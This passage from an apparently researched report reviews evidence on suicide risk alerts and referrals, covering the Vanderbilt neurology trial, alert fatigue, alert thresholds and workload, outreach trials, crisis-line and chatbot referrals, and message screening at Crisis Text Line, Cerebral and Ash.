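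### What the trial could not show

In the 30 days after these visits, the team found no recorded suicidal ideation, suicide attempts or psychiatric admissions in either group. The alerts do not explain this, because the result was the same for the 295 patients whose clinicians had a passive notice at the visit and did not act on it.

At the silent test's rate of 1 in 225, two or three suicide attempts would have followed the 596 flagged visits, so finding none could be chance. Chance is less likely to explain the absence of suicidal ideation. In the silent test, recorded ideation followed one in 23 of the highest-scoring visits, which would mean about 26 cases here. The silent test had not covered outpatient neurology, where the flagged patients may have been at much lower risk. Alternatively, the records may have missed their suicidal thoughts. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *AI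 tested for alerting clinicians of suicide risk at three VUMC clinics* (2025) describes the follow-up as a review of the centre's own records, which might not show treatment elsewhere.

The researchers had planned for at least 75 patients in each group, enough to detect a rise in assessments from 5% to 20%. If 1 in 225 flagged visits were followed by a suicide attempt, a trial would need about 49,000 flagged visits in each group to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a one-quarter reduction in attempts. The three divisions produced about 1,200 flagged visits a year, so filling both groups would take roughly 80 years. A trial of the whole system would also need a randomised group receiving usual care without any notice, which this trial lacked.

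### Alert fatigue

The trial provides little evidence on alert fatigue because its pop-ups were rare. The 71 clinicians saw 289 in six months, or about four each. Neurologists had also helped design the alert, and the team had introduced it at department seminars. Clinicians who see such an alert every day, years after anyone explained it to them, may respond less often.

According to *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017), this could happen because clinicians have too much to process or because they become desensitised to an alert they have seen many times. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites research in which clinicians' acceptance of alerts fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a visit. If that applied to the Vanderbilt pop-up, one competing alert would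 cut the 42% to about 29%.

Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, found that a malfunctioning pop-up about suicidal ideation at the Mayo Clinic had interrupted hospital nurses 141,431 times in six months, or about 780 times a day. Nurses took no action 98% of the time. The alert was supposed to prompt them to request a suicide assessment, but it responded to diagnoses such as depression anywhere on a patient's problem list, whatever the reason for the admission, and the pop-up gave nurses no way to act on it.

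Overriding an alert does not prove fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that the alert may be a duplicate or the clinician may have a good reason to reject it. The Mayo nurses may well have been right almost every time. The danger is that they would have handled a correct alert the same way, since it looked like all the others. Timing matters too. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* explained that people open a chart with a specific goal, so they dismiss an alert about something else.

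### How the threshold sets the workload

In a mental health service, many more patients have high scores. Kline-Simon, Sterling and colleagues (2020), in *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts*, applied a model from the Mental Health Research Network, a group of US health systems, to a year of records from Kaiser Permanente Northern California. The records covered 1.4 million mental health visits by about 255,000 patients. The researchers counted how many alerts the model would have produced across the region on a typical weekday, but sent none to clinicians. The last column of the table assumes 15 minutes for each evaluation.

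| Scores that trigger an alert | Alerts a day, all visits | Alerts a day, first visits only | Clinician time a day, all visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 162 | 2 | 40.5 hours |
| Top 1% | 14 | 0 | 3.5 hours |
| Top 0.5% | 4 | 0 | 1 hour |

At the 5% threshold, 6.4% of flagged visits were followed by a suicide attempt within 90 days. About 10 of the 162 alerts a day would therefore be correct, and the model would still miss 59% of the true cases. The evaluations would fill the working day of five clinicians and cost about $12,300 a day, based on Ross and colleagues' estimate of $76 per evaluation.

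The work looks lighter if all the clinicians share it. The service handled about 5,500 visits each weekday. A clinician who saw eight patients a day would get an alert about once every four working days at the 5% threshold, once every ten weeks at 1%, and once every 34 weeks at 0.5%. These figures are rough, partly because the 162 daily alerts at the 5% threshold are about 3% of weekday visits, not 5%, and Kline-Simon and colleagues do not explain the difference.

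Repeat visits account for many of the alerts. Half of the patients had 11 or more visits, and one with a persistently high score would set off an alert every time. Counting only first visits cuts the total from 162 a day to 2, but alerting only at those visits would miss anyone whose risk rose later. A compromise would be to send an alert when a patient first crosses the threshold, then hold back repeats for a few months unless the score rises sharply.

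Clinicians will also already know about some of these patients, as VA staff did with many of the veterans on their lists. If half of the 162 were already getting help for suicidal thoughts, clinicians would learn something new from only 81 alerts. The system could leave out alerts for the other 81, though those patients could still get worse.

The choice of threshold should take staffing into account because an alert doesn't help if no one has time to respond. A team that can do 40 evaluations a day but gets 162 alerts may evaluate whichever patients come first, leaving some with higher scores waiting. It would do better to raise the threshold until about 40 alerts remain. In *Exploring the Perspectives of Pediatric Health Care Providers, Youth Patients, and Caregivers*, clinicians listed resources to meet patients' needs among the conditions for using such a model well.

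But managers shouldn't treat the number of staff as fixed either. The flags are right 6.4% of the time, well above the 0.8% that Ross and colleagues required for follow-up calls to be worth the money. A service that raises its alert threshold only because it is short of clinicians is probably missing worthwhile evaluations, although the tenth evaluation of the same patient is worth less than the first.

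### Asking every patient

A clinic could instead screen every patient with a few questions. Colin Walsh, who led the trial, told Vanderbilt University Medical Center that universal screening "isn't practical in every setting". But the questions take little time. In the silent test, his team assumed one minute per patient. At that speed, screening all 7,732 neurology visits would have taken 129 hours, or less than two hours per clinician over six months, while screening only the flagged visits would have taken 10 hours. Using the model would save some time, but based on the silent test's figures, clinicians would not question half of the patients who later attempted suicide.

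Some evidence also suggests that a programme built on questions put to every patient prevents suicide attempts. Richards, Cruz and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of Integrating Suicide Care in Primary Care*, studied 19 primary care sites in Washington State that introduced such a programme at randomly assigned dates. Every patient answered two questions about depression once a year. Those with symptoms completed the PHQ-9, those with frequent thoughts of death or self-harm completed the C-SSRS, and those who reported recent intent or planning were meant to get a safety plan the same day. Suicide attempts, including deaths, in the 90 days after a visit fell from 6.0 to 4.5 per 10,000 patients.

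Safety plans rose by only 5.5 per 10,000 patients, so to explain the whole fall in suicide attempts, every four extra plans would have had to prevent one attempt. That effect seems implausibly large. The sites introduced care for depression and for alcohol and drug use at the same time, which may explain much of the fall. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening, considers the evidence for universal suicide screening insufficient, as Goklish, Haroz and colleagues (2026) note in *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification*.

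Two studies compared questionnaires with models and reached opposite results. Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues (2022), in *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning*, used 120,398 Vanderbilt visits, mostly in hospital, and counted suicide attempts within 30 days. Goklish and colleagues used the four-item Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ) and 26,896 emergency visits at an Indian Health Service facility, and counted attempts and deaths within 90 days.

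| Who gets flagged | True cases found | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| **Vanderbilt** | | |
| Highest C-SSRS risk group | 54% | 3.8% |
| Top 5% on VSAIL | 17% | 0.6% |
| Top 5% on the two combined | 70–76% | 2.3–2.6% |
| **Indian Health Service** | | |
| Positive on the ASQ | 18% | 2.2% |
| Top 5% on the local model | 43% | 3.5% |
| Either | 48% | 2.7% |
| Both | 13% | 5.0% |

Part of the explanation may be that the Indian Health Service model was developed at the same facility and used patients' earlier screening answers, which VSAIL did not. The ASQ had never been validated among American Indian patients. Models can also perform poorly outside the setting where they were developed. In *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, the Vanderbilt model ranked patients much less accurately than one from the Mental Health Research Network.

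In both studies, the questionnaire and a model together found more cases than the questionnaire alone. The questionnaire and the model draw on different information. At Vanderbilt, the C-SSRS was most accurate over the next seven days and less accurate over longer periods, while VSAIL became slightly more accurate over longer periods.

This makes a model most useful as a check on the questionnaire. Staff at the Indian Health Service facility were supposed to screen everyone, but 37% of visits had no recorded screen, and none of the patients who died by suicide had screened positive in the previous 90 days. A model can flag people whom staff forgot to ask or who denied having suicidal thoughts. Using it to decide whom to screen, as in the Vanderbilt trial, makes sense only where staff would otherwise screen hardly anyone. Goklish and colleagues consider it ethically problematic to stop screening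 patients just because a model gives them a low score.

### Trials that count attempts

A larger trial has put the Mental Health Research Network's model in this supporting role at mental health clinics in three US health systems, which started using it in a random order. Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues (2025), in *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial*, explain that if a flagged patient skips the PHQ-9 or denies suicidal thoughts on it, the clinician should give the C-SSRS as though the answer had been positive. The main outcome is suicide attempts, fatal or not, within 90 and 180 days. Tundra Space's *Implementation of Suicide Risk Models in Health Systems* lists a planned enrolment of 394,000 and a completion date of January 2026, but the investigators have not yet published results.

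Whether Vanderbilt itself followed up on the trial is less certain. Veeva's *Clinical Decision Support to Prevent Suicide* described a plan to extend the alerts to other specialties over the next 18 months if the neurology trial met its goals. In *From Publication to Pragmatic Trial*, Walsh (2025) presented this work and a second trial, which was about preventing blood clots.

Another trial, which TrialX's *Effectiveness and Implementation of a Clinician Decision Support System* lists as still recruiting, aims to enrol 4,000 emergency psychiatric patients. Clinicians receive risk scores for a random subset of them, and the researchers count suicide attempts over six months. Such a trial can be far smaller than one in neurology because attempts are much more common in this group. If one in ten patients would otherwise attempt suicide in that time, two groups of 2,000 would be just enough to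 detect a one-quarter reduction in that rate.

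## What happens when flagged people are contacted

An accurate flag helps only if the contact that follows it does some good. If referrals rarely prevent harm, a flag must be much more accurate to justify one. In a randomised trial of nearly 19,000 outpatients with frequent suicidal thoughts, one outreach programme made no clear difference to self-harm and another appeared to increase it. Smaller studies of whether people follow up a referral or answer a clinician's call have found that many do neither.

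### Outreach to 18,882 patients

Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2022) ran a trial in four US health systems, reported in *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training*. They used routine records to find patients who had answered "more than half the days" or "nearly every day" to item 9 of the PHQ-9, and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group continued with usual care and never heard from the researchers. The researchers offered the other two groups extra help for up to a year, on top of any existing treatment.

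In *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation* (Simon and Shortreed, 2021), patients received an invitation in their online health account that expressed concern and explained the programme. Staff sent a reminder after three days without a reply, repeated the invitation four and eight weeks later, and then stopped.

In the care management group, a care manager checked in regularly, asked the C-SSRS questions each time and passed recommendations to the patient's own clinicians. Most of this happened through written messages, with phone calls as a backup. The skills training group got online videos on four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), including mindfulness and paced breathing, along with encouragement and reminders from a coach. Full DBT, which combines individual and group therapy, reduces repeat self-harm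 among people who volunteer for it.

| | Usual care | Care management | Skills training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 6,187 | 6,230 | 6,227 |
| Ever took part | – | 31% | 39% |
| Still taking part after three months | – | 26% | 12% |
| Still taking part after nine months | – | 17% | 2% |
| Self-harm within 18 months | 3.1% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| Hazard ratio for self-harm (97.5% CI) | – | 1.07 (0.84–1.37) | 1.29 (1.02–1.64) |
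| Hazard ratio for self-harm leading to death or hospital (97.5% CI) | – | 1.03 (0.71–1.51) | 1.34 (0.94–1.91) |

For every 1,000 people offered skills training, about eight more harmed themselves than would have without the offer. For care management, the confidence interval includes a reduction in self-harm of up to 16%. This just excludes the 17% reduction that Ross and colleagues assumed for follow-up calls, but this trial tested mainly written messages and counted some self-injury without intent to die.

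Patients in touch with a coach might have been more likely to go to hospital after harming themselves, or to admit that an injury was deliberate, which would have inflated the count of self-harm. But the hazard ratio was about the same for self-harm that led to death or a hospital stay, where patients have less choice about seeking care. Better targeting might not have helped, since Simon and Shortreed found no clear difference, in an early analysis, in either programme's effect between patients with low and high predicted risk.

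### Why skills training may have done harm

The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour* quotes Simon and colleagues' suggestion that such limited help may have disappointed some patients and left them "more discouraged". The NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022) gives some support for this, reporting that in both programmes, patients who started and then stopped within three months had the highest risk of self-harm, while those who declined had the lowest.

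People may drop out because they are already getting worse, so this pattern is weak evidence on its own. But it fits the difference between the two programmes, since about 27% of the skills training group started and stopped within three months, compared with 5% of the care management group. If all the extra self-harm occurred among that 27%, taking part briefly must have roughly doubled their risk. That would be a large effect for a few videos and reminders, so chance may explain part of the result.

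The Mental Elf, a website that summarises mental health research, offers another explanation. The programme used four skills from a full treatment but left out the group and the in-person contact, which may be what makes the treatment work. Simon and Shortreed also wondered whether they had "skipped a step" by going from trials of a few hundred motivated volunteers to thousands of patients who hadn't asked for help.

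Automated outreach resembles the skills programme in being brief, cheap and unsolicited, and it often relies on reminders. Simon told the NIH Collaboratory that a team needs ongoing feedback and should stop contacting anyone who finds the outreach unhelpful. The trial isn't evidence against screening itself, and Simon and colleagues said so, according to Psychiatric News (2022). SPRC's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* points out that the patients all had access to specialist mental health care. The same outreach might do more for people who have none.

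### Answering people's reasons for not calling

*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) tested a referral that responds to people's objections. The trial ran on Koko, an anonymous app where users post about stressful situations and help one another see them differently. Software checked each post for signs of a crisis, and three trained moderators reviewed uncertain cases, usually within two minutes.

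The system flagged 1,580 of the 29,304 users who posted. In an earlier test, 90% of the software's flags were correct, but judging from the accuracy figures, about a fifth of the posts in that test showed a crisis, a far higher share than among real users. In the trial, 65.5% of flagged users agreed that they were in crisis. The rest said the system was mistaken or they had been writing about somebody else.

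All flagged users saw a list of crisis services. The app then asked the treatment group how likely they were to use one, and 21.8% answered "very likely". The others could choose from a list of reasons for not calling and read a short reply to each. The most common reasons were that they just wanted to chat (53%), didn't want the police called (43%) and found their thoughts too intense (31%). The app told users worried about the police that fewer than 1% of calls to lifelines lead to an emergency visit.

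When the app followed up, typically about 11 hours later, 48.9% of the treatment group said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of those who had seen only the list. The relative increase was 23% (95% confidence interval 3% to 46%). But only 41% of the flagged users answered the follow-up. If none of the others used a service, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, which means one extra person used a service for every 23 in the treatment group.

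Users' reports of using a crisis service may be unreliable. The app had just encouraged the treatment group to use one, which gave them more reason to say they had. Of the users who had said they weren't in crisis, 41% later reported using a crisis service, about the same share as among other users. Jaroszewski and his co-authors, one of whom co-founded Koko, took this as a sign that some users had hidden a crisis. It could also mean that people said yes after only opening a link.

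A Dutch trial, reported in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024), measured clicks to a helpline instead. It recruited people who had taken a self-test on the website of 113, the national suicide prevention helpline, and who had severe suicidal thoughts but little interest in contacting the helpline. Participants gave a reason for their reluctance, then half read a reply tailored to that reason and half read general advice. Among those who finished, 33.1% of the tailored group clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the general advice group (odds ratio 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.18). Yet the tailored group rated themselves more likely to contact the helpline later. If replies like these affect people's stated intentions more than their behavior, the Koko result is probably too optimistic.

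Both Dutch groups clicked far more often than the site's usual visitors, fewer than 10% of whom go from the self-test to the contact page. Some of the gap may be because the people in the trial had volunteered for a study. They also all reached a screen with just two buttons, "exit" and "helpline", which may have mattered more than the wording of the advice.

In a smaller study, repeating the prompt did not help. Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, sent 74 adults with recent suicidal thoughts six short surveys a day for two weeks. A tool based on the Koko messages appeared whenever someone rated their suicidal intent above 1 out of 10. It appeared 221 times to 36 people, who responded 87% of the time, but none reported using a crisis service afterwards. Many may not have needed one, given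 how low the threshold was. The most common reasons people gave for not using one were that the services wouldn't help, that they wanted to handle things themselves, and that calling would take too much time or effort.

### When a clinician calls

Several research teams have had a clinician phone the person instead. *Suicide risk and REDCap* (Brenner, Sullan and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials, one of US Navy sailors and one of veterans with depression or suicidal thoughts. Participants filled in regular surveys on REDCap, a research data platform, and answers above a threshold alerted a licensed clinician. *The Prevalence and Incidence of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior* (Jaroszewski, Bailen and colleagues, 2025) describes similar alerts in a trial of an app for body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with perceived flaws in one's appearance.

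In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) did the same for Sona, a mental health chatbot. Any answer above "not at all" on item 9 triggered an alert. In the study's second phase, an AI model also checked each finished conversation for signs of suicidal thoughts. When clinicians reached someone, they used the ASQ, which asks about recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts, then about current suicidal thoughts.

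| Study | Participants | Alerts | Contacts made | Result of assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sailors | 279 | 55 | 38 of 55 | 18 at increased risk, none imminent |
| Veterans | 69 | 200 | 89 of 125 attempted | 83 low, 5 intermediate, 1 high |
| Body dysmorphic disorder app | 80 | 12, from 11 people | All but one | All low |
| Sona, first phase | 624 | 81 | 25 of 81 | 7 of 22 positive, none acute |
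| Sona, second phase | 650 | 284, from 172 people | 98 of 284 | 41 of 71 positive, 1 acute |

Clinicians seldom found an emergency. The body dysmorphic disorder trial excluded people with active suicidal thoughts in the past month, so its low-risk results are not surprising. Two of its 12 alerts were about worsening symptoms, not thoughts of death or suicide. The clinicians still made or reviewed a safety plan with everyone they reached, which may have been worthwhile.

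A flag may have been right even if the person gets a low rating on the phone. The surveys asked about the past week or two, and the REDCap teams checked alerts only on business days, so the worst may have passed before anyone called. People may also disclose less to a clinician than on a questionnaire. In Sona's first phase, 15 of the 22 people assessed answered no to all four of the clinician's opening questions, even though they had just reported some thoughts of death or self-harm on item 9. Some may have meant passive thoughts or self-injury by their item 9 answer, while others may have been afraid of what would happen if they said yes to the clinician.

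Sona's clinicians first tried to reach people about 11 minutes after an alert, but reached only 31% of the flagged people in the first phase and 42% in the second, after adding text messages. Texts accounted for 28 of the 98 contacts. Low contact rates are a serious problem because the people who don't answer may be at higher risk. The one person with an acute result had not responded to calls, emails or texts after an alert at the start of the study. A month later, after another alert, they replied by text and disclosed current suicidal thoughts and a plan. A clinician requested a welfare check. The person told police they had no suicidal intent, and they did not go to hospital.

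In the veterans' trial, if the first call found low risk, clinicians treated that person's scores as their normal level and considered calling again after later alerts only if the scores rose. This is partly why 200 alerts led to 125 attempts to call. None of these studies compared flagged people who got a call with similar people who did not, so they show that calls are feasible but not that calls prevent self-harm.

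### Warm handoffs and crisis lines

The evidence for warm handoffs is fairly narrow. The study of adolescents that Saltz and Leibowicz cite compared warm handoffs with electronic referrals at a children's clinic that had mental health services on site, and measured whether patients engaged with those services. The study found a correlation, which may have arisen because staff made warm handoffs for the keenest families. A chatbot company usually has no mental health staff on site, so the closest equivalent is to connect the person to a counsellor during the conversation.

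It is hard to tell whether crisis lines prevent suicide attempts, because many callers would feel better later without the call and researchers can hardly turn people away at random. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, therefore accepted studies with no comparison group. A newer review, *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, included 24 studies, but only three looked at messages sent to people whose online activity suggested a risk, the closest match to an automated alert.

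### Wording, timing and intensity

There appears to be no randomised trial of referral by a chatbot. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* found no research that followed young users over time to see whether talking to a chatbot affected their risk or led them to seek help. It also cites a study of adults who had used chatbots in a crisis. None reported using a crisis line the chatbot had recommended, and some found the referral itself distressing.

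Repeating a helpline number can drive people away. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, quote someone who was frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and who went to sleep without calling. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) draws on clinical guidelines and expert consensus to propose a more flexible approach, in which a chatbot should name a specific source of help, admit its own limits, ask what makes it hard to get help, and persist more when the person has disclosed something more severe. Asking about obstacles is worthwhile even if it persuades few people, because the answer may point to a different kind of help.

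That help doesn't have to come from a professional. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Most were already in clinical care, and 21% had turned to AI because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. People whose chatbot had suggested a friend, relative or peer were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted, but those whose chatbot had suggested a professional were no more likely to report contacting one. The survey can't show cause, since chatbots may suggest friends more often to people who have supportive ones. Asked how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal disclosure, 22% ranked an immediate connection to a human first and 25% ranked it last. This split is a good reason to offer a choice when the danger isn't immediate.

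A referral should also match what the person has said. When people reported even a feeling that life was empty, Jaroszewski, Bailen and colleagues' app told them to seek professional help immediately, and to go to an emergency room if they felt unsafe. The researchers now recommend following newer expert advice, under which pop-ups can list crisis services but shouldn't send everyone with suicidal thoughts to hospital. A clinician should speak to the person before deciding whether to send them there.

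The best time to offer a connection is probably during the conversation, while the person is still there to accept it. If a clinician may call later, the app should say so clearly at the start. Sona's users had seen a notice about this, but several of the seven the researchers interviewed were still surprised by the call. They generally appreciated it, though. One suggested a separate page at sign-up, and another wanted to know how soon to expect a call.

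A link to a crisis service costs so little that even a small benefit justifies showing it. Calls from clinicians cost more, and the best evidence for them is a modest fall in suicide attempts in the Veterans Affairs programme, which was not a randomised trial. Calls make most sense for people who report intent or a plan, followed by a text message if they don't answer. The case for a long series of automated lessons and reminders is the weakest, because the large trial of one found more self-harm. Anyone who runs such a programme should compare it with usual care and have a person check on users who stop taking part.

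## Message screening at Crisis Text Line, Cerebral and Ash

Some services screen messages quickly enough to respond while the person is still there. Crisis Text Line, a US nonprofit whose trained volunteers counsel people by text, uses flags to decide whom to answer first. Cerebral, an online mental health provider, sends flagged messages to its own crisis specialists. Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, shows flagged users crisis resources but does not alert a clinician. All three try to detect what someone is expressing now, but the harm caused by a mistake differs by service.

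| | What a flag does | Who reads the message | If the software misses someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis Text Line | Moves the texter up the queue | A counsellor, as for every texter | The texter waits longer |
| Cerebral | Posts the message to crisis specialists | A specialist, within minutes | Other staff may find the message later |
| Ash | Displays crisis resources | Nobody, in normal use | Only the chatbot's own reply can help |

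### Ranking the queue at Crisis Text Line

People in the United States contacted Crisis Text Line more than 1.5 million times in 2025, according to its *Annual Trends*. The first issue of Interconnected reports that about a quarter of the service's conversations involve suicidal thoughts and fewer than 1% need emergency services. Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* (2017) reports that texters at imminent risk are most numerous between midnight and 4 a.m. It defines imminent risk as wanting to die, having a specific plan and the means to carry it out, and intending to act within 24 hours.

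When Crisis Text Line launched in 2013, its software searched each texter's opening messages for 50 words that staff had chosen mostly by instinct. Any match moved the texter to the top of the queue. The software flagged people who wrote that they were "not suicidal, just depressed" and missed people who described what they were about to do without using a listed word.

By 2017 the service had replaced the list with a statistical model that learned which words and phrases were most common in the opening messages of texters whom counsellors later rated as high-risk. In a test on more than 45,000 new conversations, Crisis Text Line found 52% fewer false positives and a 13% lower miss rate. The model no longer flagged some people who were grieving for a friend who had died by suicide. Its overall accuracy of 90.2% is less informative, because software that flagged nobody would be right 90% of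 the time if one texter in ten was at high risk. A later version, described in Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis*, used neural networks and found 86% of people at severe imminent risk.

The flag affects only the order in which people reach a counsellor, so missing one in seven is less alarming than it would be if the flag determined who got help. Suppose 20 people are waiting and a counsellor becomes free every minute. If the software moves the last person to the front, that person waits one minute instead of 20, and the other 19 each wait a minute longer. If it misses that person, they wait 20 minutes and then reach a counsellor, who assesses the risk of anyone with suicidal thoughts. If it moves the wrong person, 19 people each wait an extra minute. The total waiting time is the same in every case, and a ranking error makes some people wait longer but doesn't prevent anyone from getting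 care.

This limits the harm from false positives but doesn't eliminate it. If the software flagged 15 of the 20, the person in most danger could still wait 15 minutes. Kids Help Phone, a Canadian service that uses a triage algorithm owned by Crisis Text Line, avoids this by giving few people priority. *FAIIR* (Obadinma, Lachana and colleagues, 2024) reports that 13% of Kids Help Phone's conversations had a high-risk label and the other 87% a medium-risk one.

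Ranking seems to have shortened waits. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention of mental health* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) cites Crisis Text Line figures showing that the median wait for high-risk texters fell from 8 minutes to 3. The slowest quarter of them waited at least 35 minutes before the change and at least 11 minutes afterwards.

Screening errors can do more than delay help, because many people leave the queue before they reach a counsellor. In *Using Discrete-Event Simulation to Model Web-Based Crisis Counseling Service Operation*, Chiang, Law and Yip (2024) studied Open Up, a text counselling service for young people in Hong Kong. Of the users who accepted its terms of service, 42% left before a counsellor took their case. The researchers estimated that users would wait about four minutes on average before giving up, with waiting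 times following an exponential distribution. Under that distribution, 48% of users would still be waiting after three minutes and only 14% after eight. Crisis Text Line's users may be more patient, but if they behave similarly, cutting the wait from eight minutes to three would keep many people who would otherwise have left.

Phone callers also disconnect before anyone answers. In Nevada in 2025, about 11% of callers to the 988 line did so, according to *Utilization and Operational Performance of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline*. Some services cannot answer everyone who waits. Swaminathan and colleagues note that in 2020 the national lifeline responded to only about 30% of chats and 56% of texts. In such a queue, the ranking determines who gets help, and someone it misses may get none.

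Users can also learn to manipulate the ranking. Open Up once used a chatbot to ask people about their own risk and moved those who reported higher risk up the queue. The chatbot rated 30% of cases as high-risk or in crisis, while counsellors gave those ratings to 1% of the cases they screened themselves. The service suspended the system in November 2019, after spot checks showed that some users were exaggerating to jump the queue. Software that analyses people's messages is harder to manipulate than a questionnaire, as long as users don't know which phrases it is set to detect.

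### Cerebral's crisis-message detector

Cerebral's patients can message their care team about appointments and medication, and some also write when they are in crisis. Swaminathan and colleagues built Crisis Message Detector-1 to find those messages. Every ten minutes, a script collects patients' messages, and a filter keeps only those that contain at least one of 275 words and phrases, such as "hopelessness" and "negative thoughts". A logistic regression model then scores the remaining messages using the words and short phrases in them, giving more weight to terms that are rare in other messages.

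If the score is above a threshold, the script posts the message to a channel on Slack, a workplace chat program, with a link to the patient's record. A crisis specialist reads the message before anyone contacts the patient in response, and clicks a button to mark the flag as appropriate or inappropriate. The system screens for suicidal thoughts, self-injury, domestic violence and thoughts of killing someone else, and the researchers counted ambiguous messages such as "I need help" as crises. A correct flag therefore doesn't always mean that the patient is suicidal.

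The team explicitly decided how to weigh missed crises against false positives, which few services do. It asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many false positives they would be willing to read to avoid missing one crisis. After discussing the answers, the group settled on 20. With *c* = 1 and *b* = 20, the rule for acting on a flag, *p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*), gives a threshold of 1/21, or 4.8%. However, the model's scores were not accurate probabilities, because its training set was small and about a third of the messages in it were crises. The researchers therefore chose a threshold of 1%, which gave the lowest total of errors in their data when each missed crisis counted as 20 false positives.

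A ratio of 20 to 1 may be too low. Specialists spent about a minute on each post, so at the $76 that Ross and colleagues estimated for a 15-minute evaluation, 20 false positives would cost about $100 of staff time. That seems a small price for finding someone in crisis. On the other hand, a miss at Cerebral usually means only a delay, since company policy requires staff to pass any crisis message they find to the specialists. The group included no patients, who might have weighed that delay differently.

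Kids Help Phone faced a similar choice with much less at stake. Its FAIIR software suggests topic labels for conversations to reduce counsellors' paperwork. Lowering the threshold for suggesting a label from 0.5 to 0.25 raised the share of suicide-related conversations the software found from 73% to 87%, but the share of its suicide labels that were correct fell from 75% to 63%. Obadinma and colleagues chose the lower threshold. A counsellor who has just had the conversation can easily remove a wrong label.

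Cerebral ran its detector on every patient message in October 2022. The bottom row of the table is calculated from the reported accuracy and the 17 crises the researchers found the detector had missed.

| Stage | Messages | Crises among them |
|---|---|---|
| Sent by patients | 102,471 | 533 |
| Passed the word filter | 9,795 | 529 |
| Posted to specialists | about 780 | about 516 |

The specialists saw about 25 posts a day, of which about 17 were real crises. The system had a sensitivity of about 97% and a positive predictive value of 66%. Its positive predictive value is far higher than that of models that predict suicide attempts from health records, mainly because it detects crises rather than predicting them.

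The published figures are inconsistent, though. One table lists 28 crises that the filter discarded, while the analysis of missed cases counts four. If 28 is right, the sensitivity was about 93%. The reported threshold of 1% is also in doubt. In an earlier test on labelled messages, the model wrongly flagged 88% of those that were not crises, compared with 3% of the filtered messages in live use. Swaminathan and colleagues attribute the difference to harder messages in the test, which patients had sent in the week before a crisis. But about 70% of the non-crisis messages in the labelled set were a random sample of those that had passed the filter, like the live ones. The median non-crisis message in live use scored 1.9%, so a threshold of 1% would have flagged more than half of them. The threshold in live use may have been higher than reported.

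The researchers also had no independent count of missed crises. They learned of a miss only if another member of staff noticed the message and a specialist recorded it, and they assumed that every other unflagged message was harmless. A crisis message that neither the software nor the staff recognised would count as a correct negative, so the true sensitivity is probably lower than reported.

The main result is a faster response. With the system, the median time from a patient sending a crisis message to a specialist dealing with it was 8 to 13 minutes, depending on the day. Before the system, Cerebral's response time for chat messages averaged more than nine hours. The comparison exaggerates the improvement somewhat, because a few very slow replies can raise an average but hardly affect a median, and the earlier figure does not appear to be limited to crises. Even so, the choice of statistic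 alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Most of the remaining delay came before the message reached Slack, so running the script more often would probably shorten it. But the measured delay ended when the specialist clicked the button, whether or not they had reached the patient. At Sona, the chatbot whose clinicians called people within about 11 minutes of an alert, fewer than half of the flagged people responded. Swaminathan and colleagues did not measure how many patients their specialists reached, or whether fewer patients went to hospital.

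Supportiv, an anonymous peer support service where users talk in small groups, avoids this problem by sending its alerts to the trained moderator already in the conversation. In *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (2026), moderators followed up an average of about 71 seconds after an alert and asked the person directly whether they wanted to kill themselves right now. If the person said yes or could not confirm that they were safe, the moderator sent them to a screen with one-click links to crisis services. Moderators sent 5,472 users to this screen in 2024. All the researchers were current or former Supportiv employees, and they did not report how many of those users contacted a service. Still, asking takes little effort and settles many doubtful alerts before anyone makes a referral.

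### The audit of Ash

Ash has no moderator or crisis team behind it. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two separate safeguards. The first is the chatbot itself, which Slingshot trained partly on de-identified psychotherapy records. It is supposed to recognise risk and recommend 988 or a local equivalent. The second is a classifier that screens the user's messages but has no access to what the chatbot is doing. A fast model picks out messages that might indicate risk, and a slower language model checks them. If the second model also finds risk, the app displays a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns.

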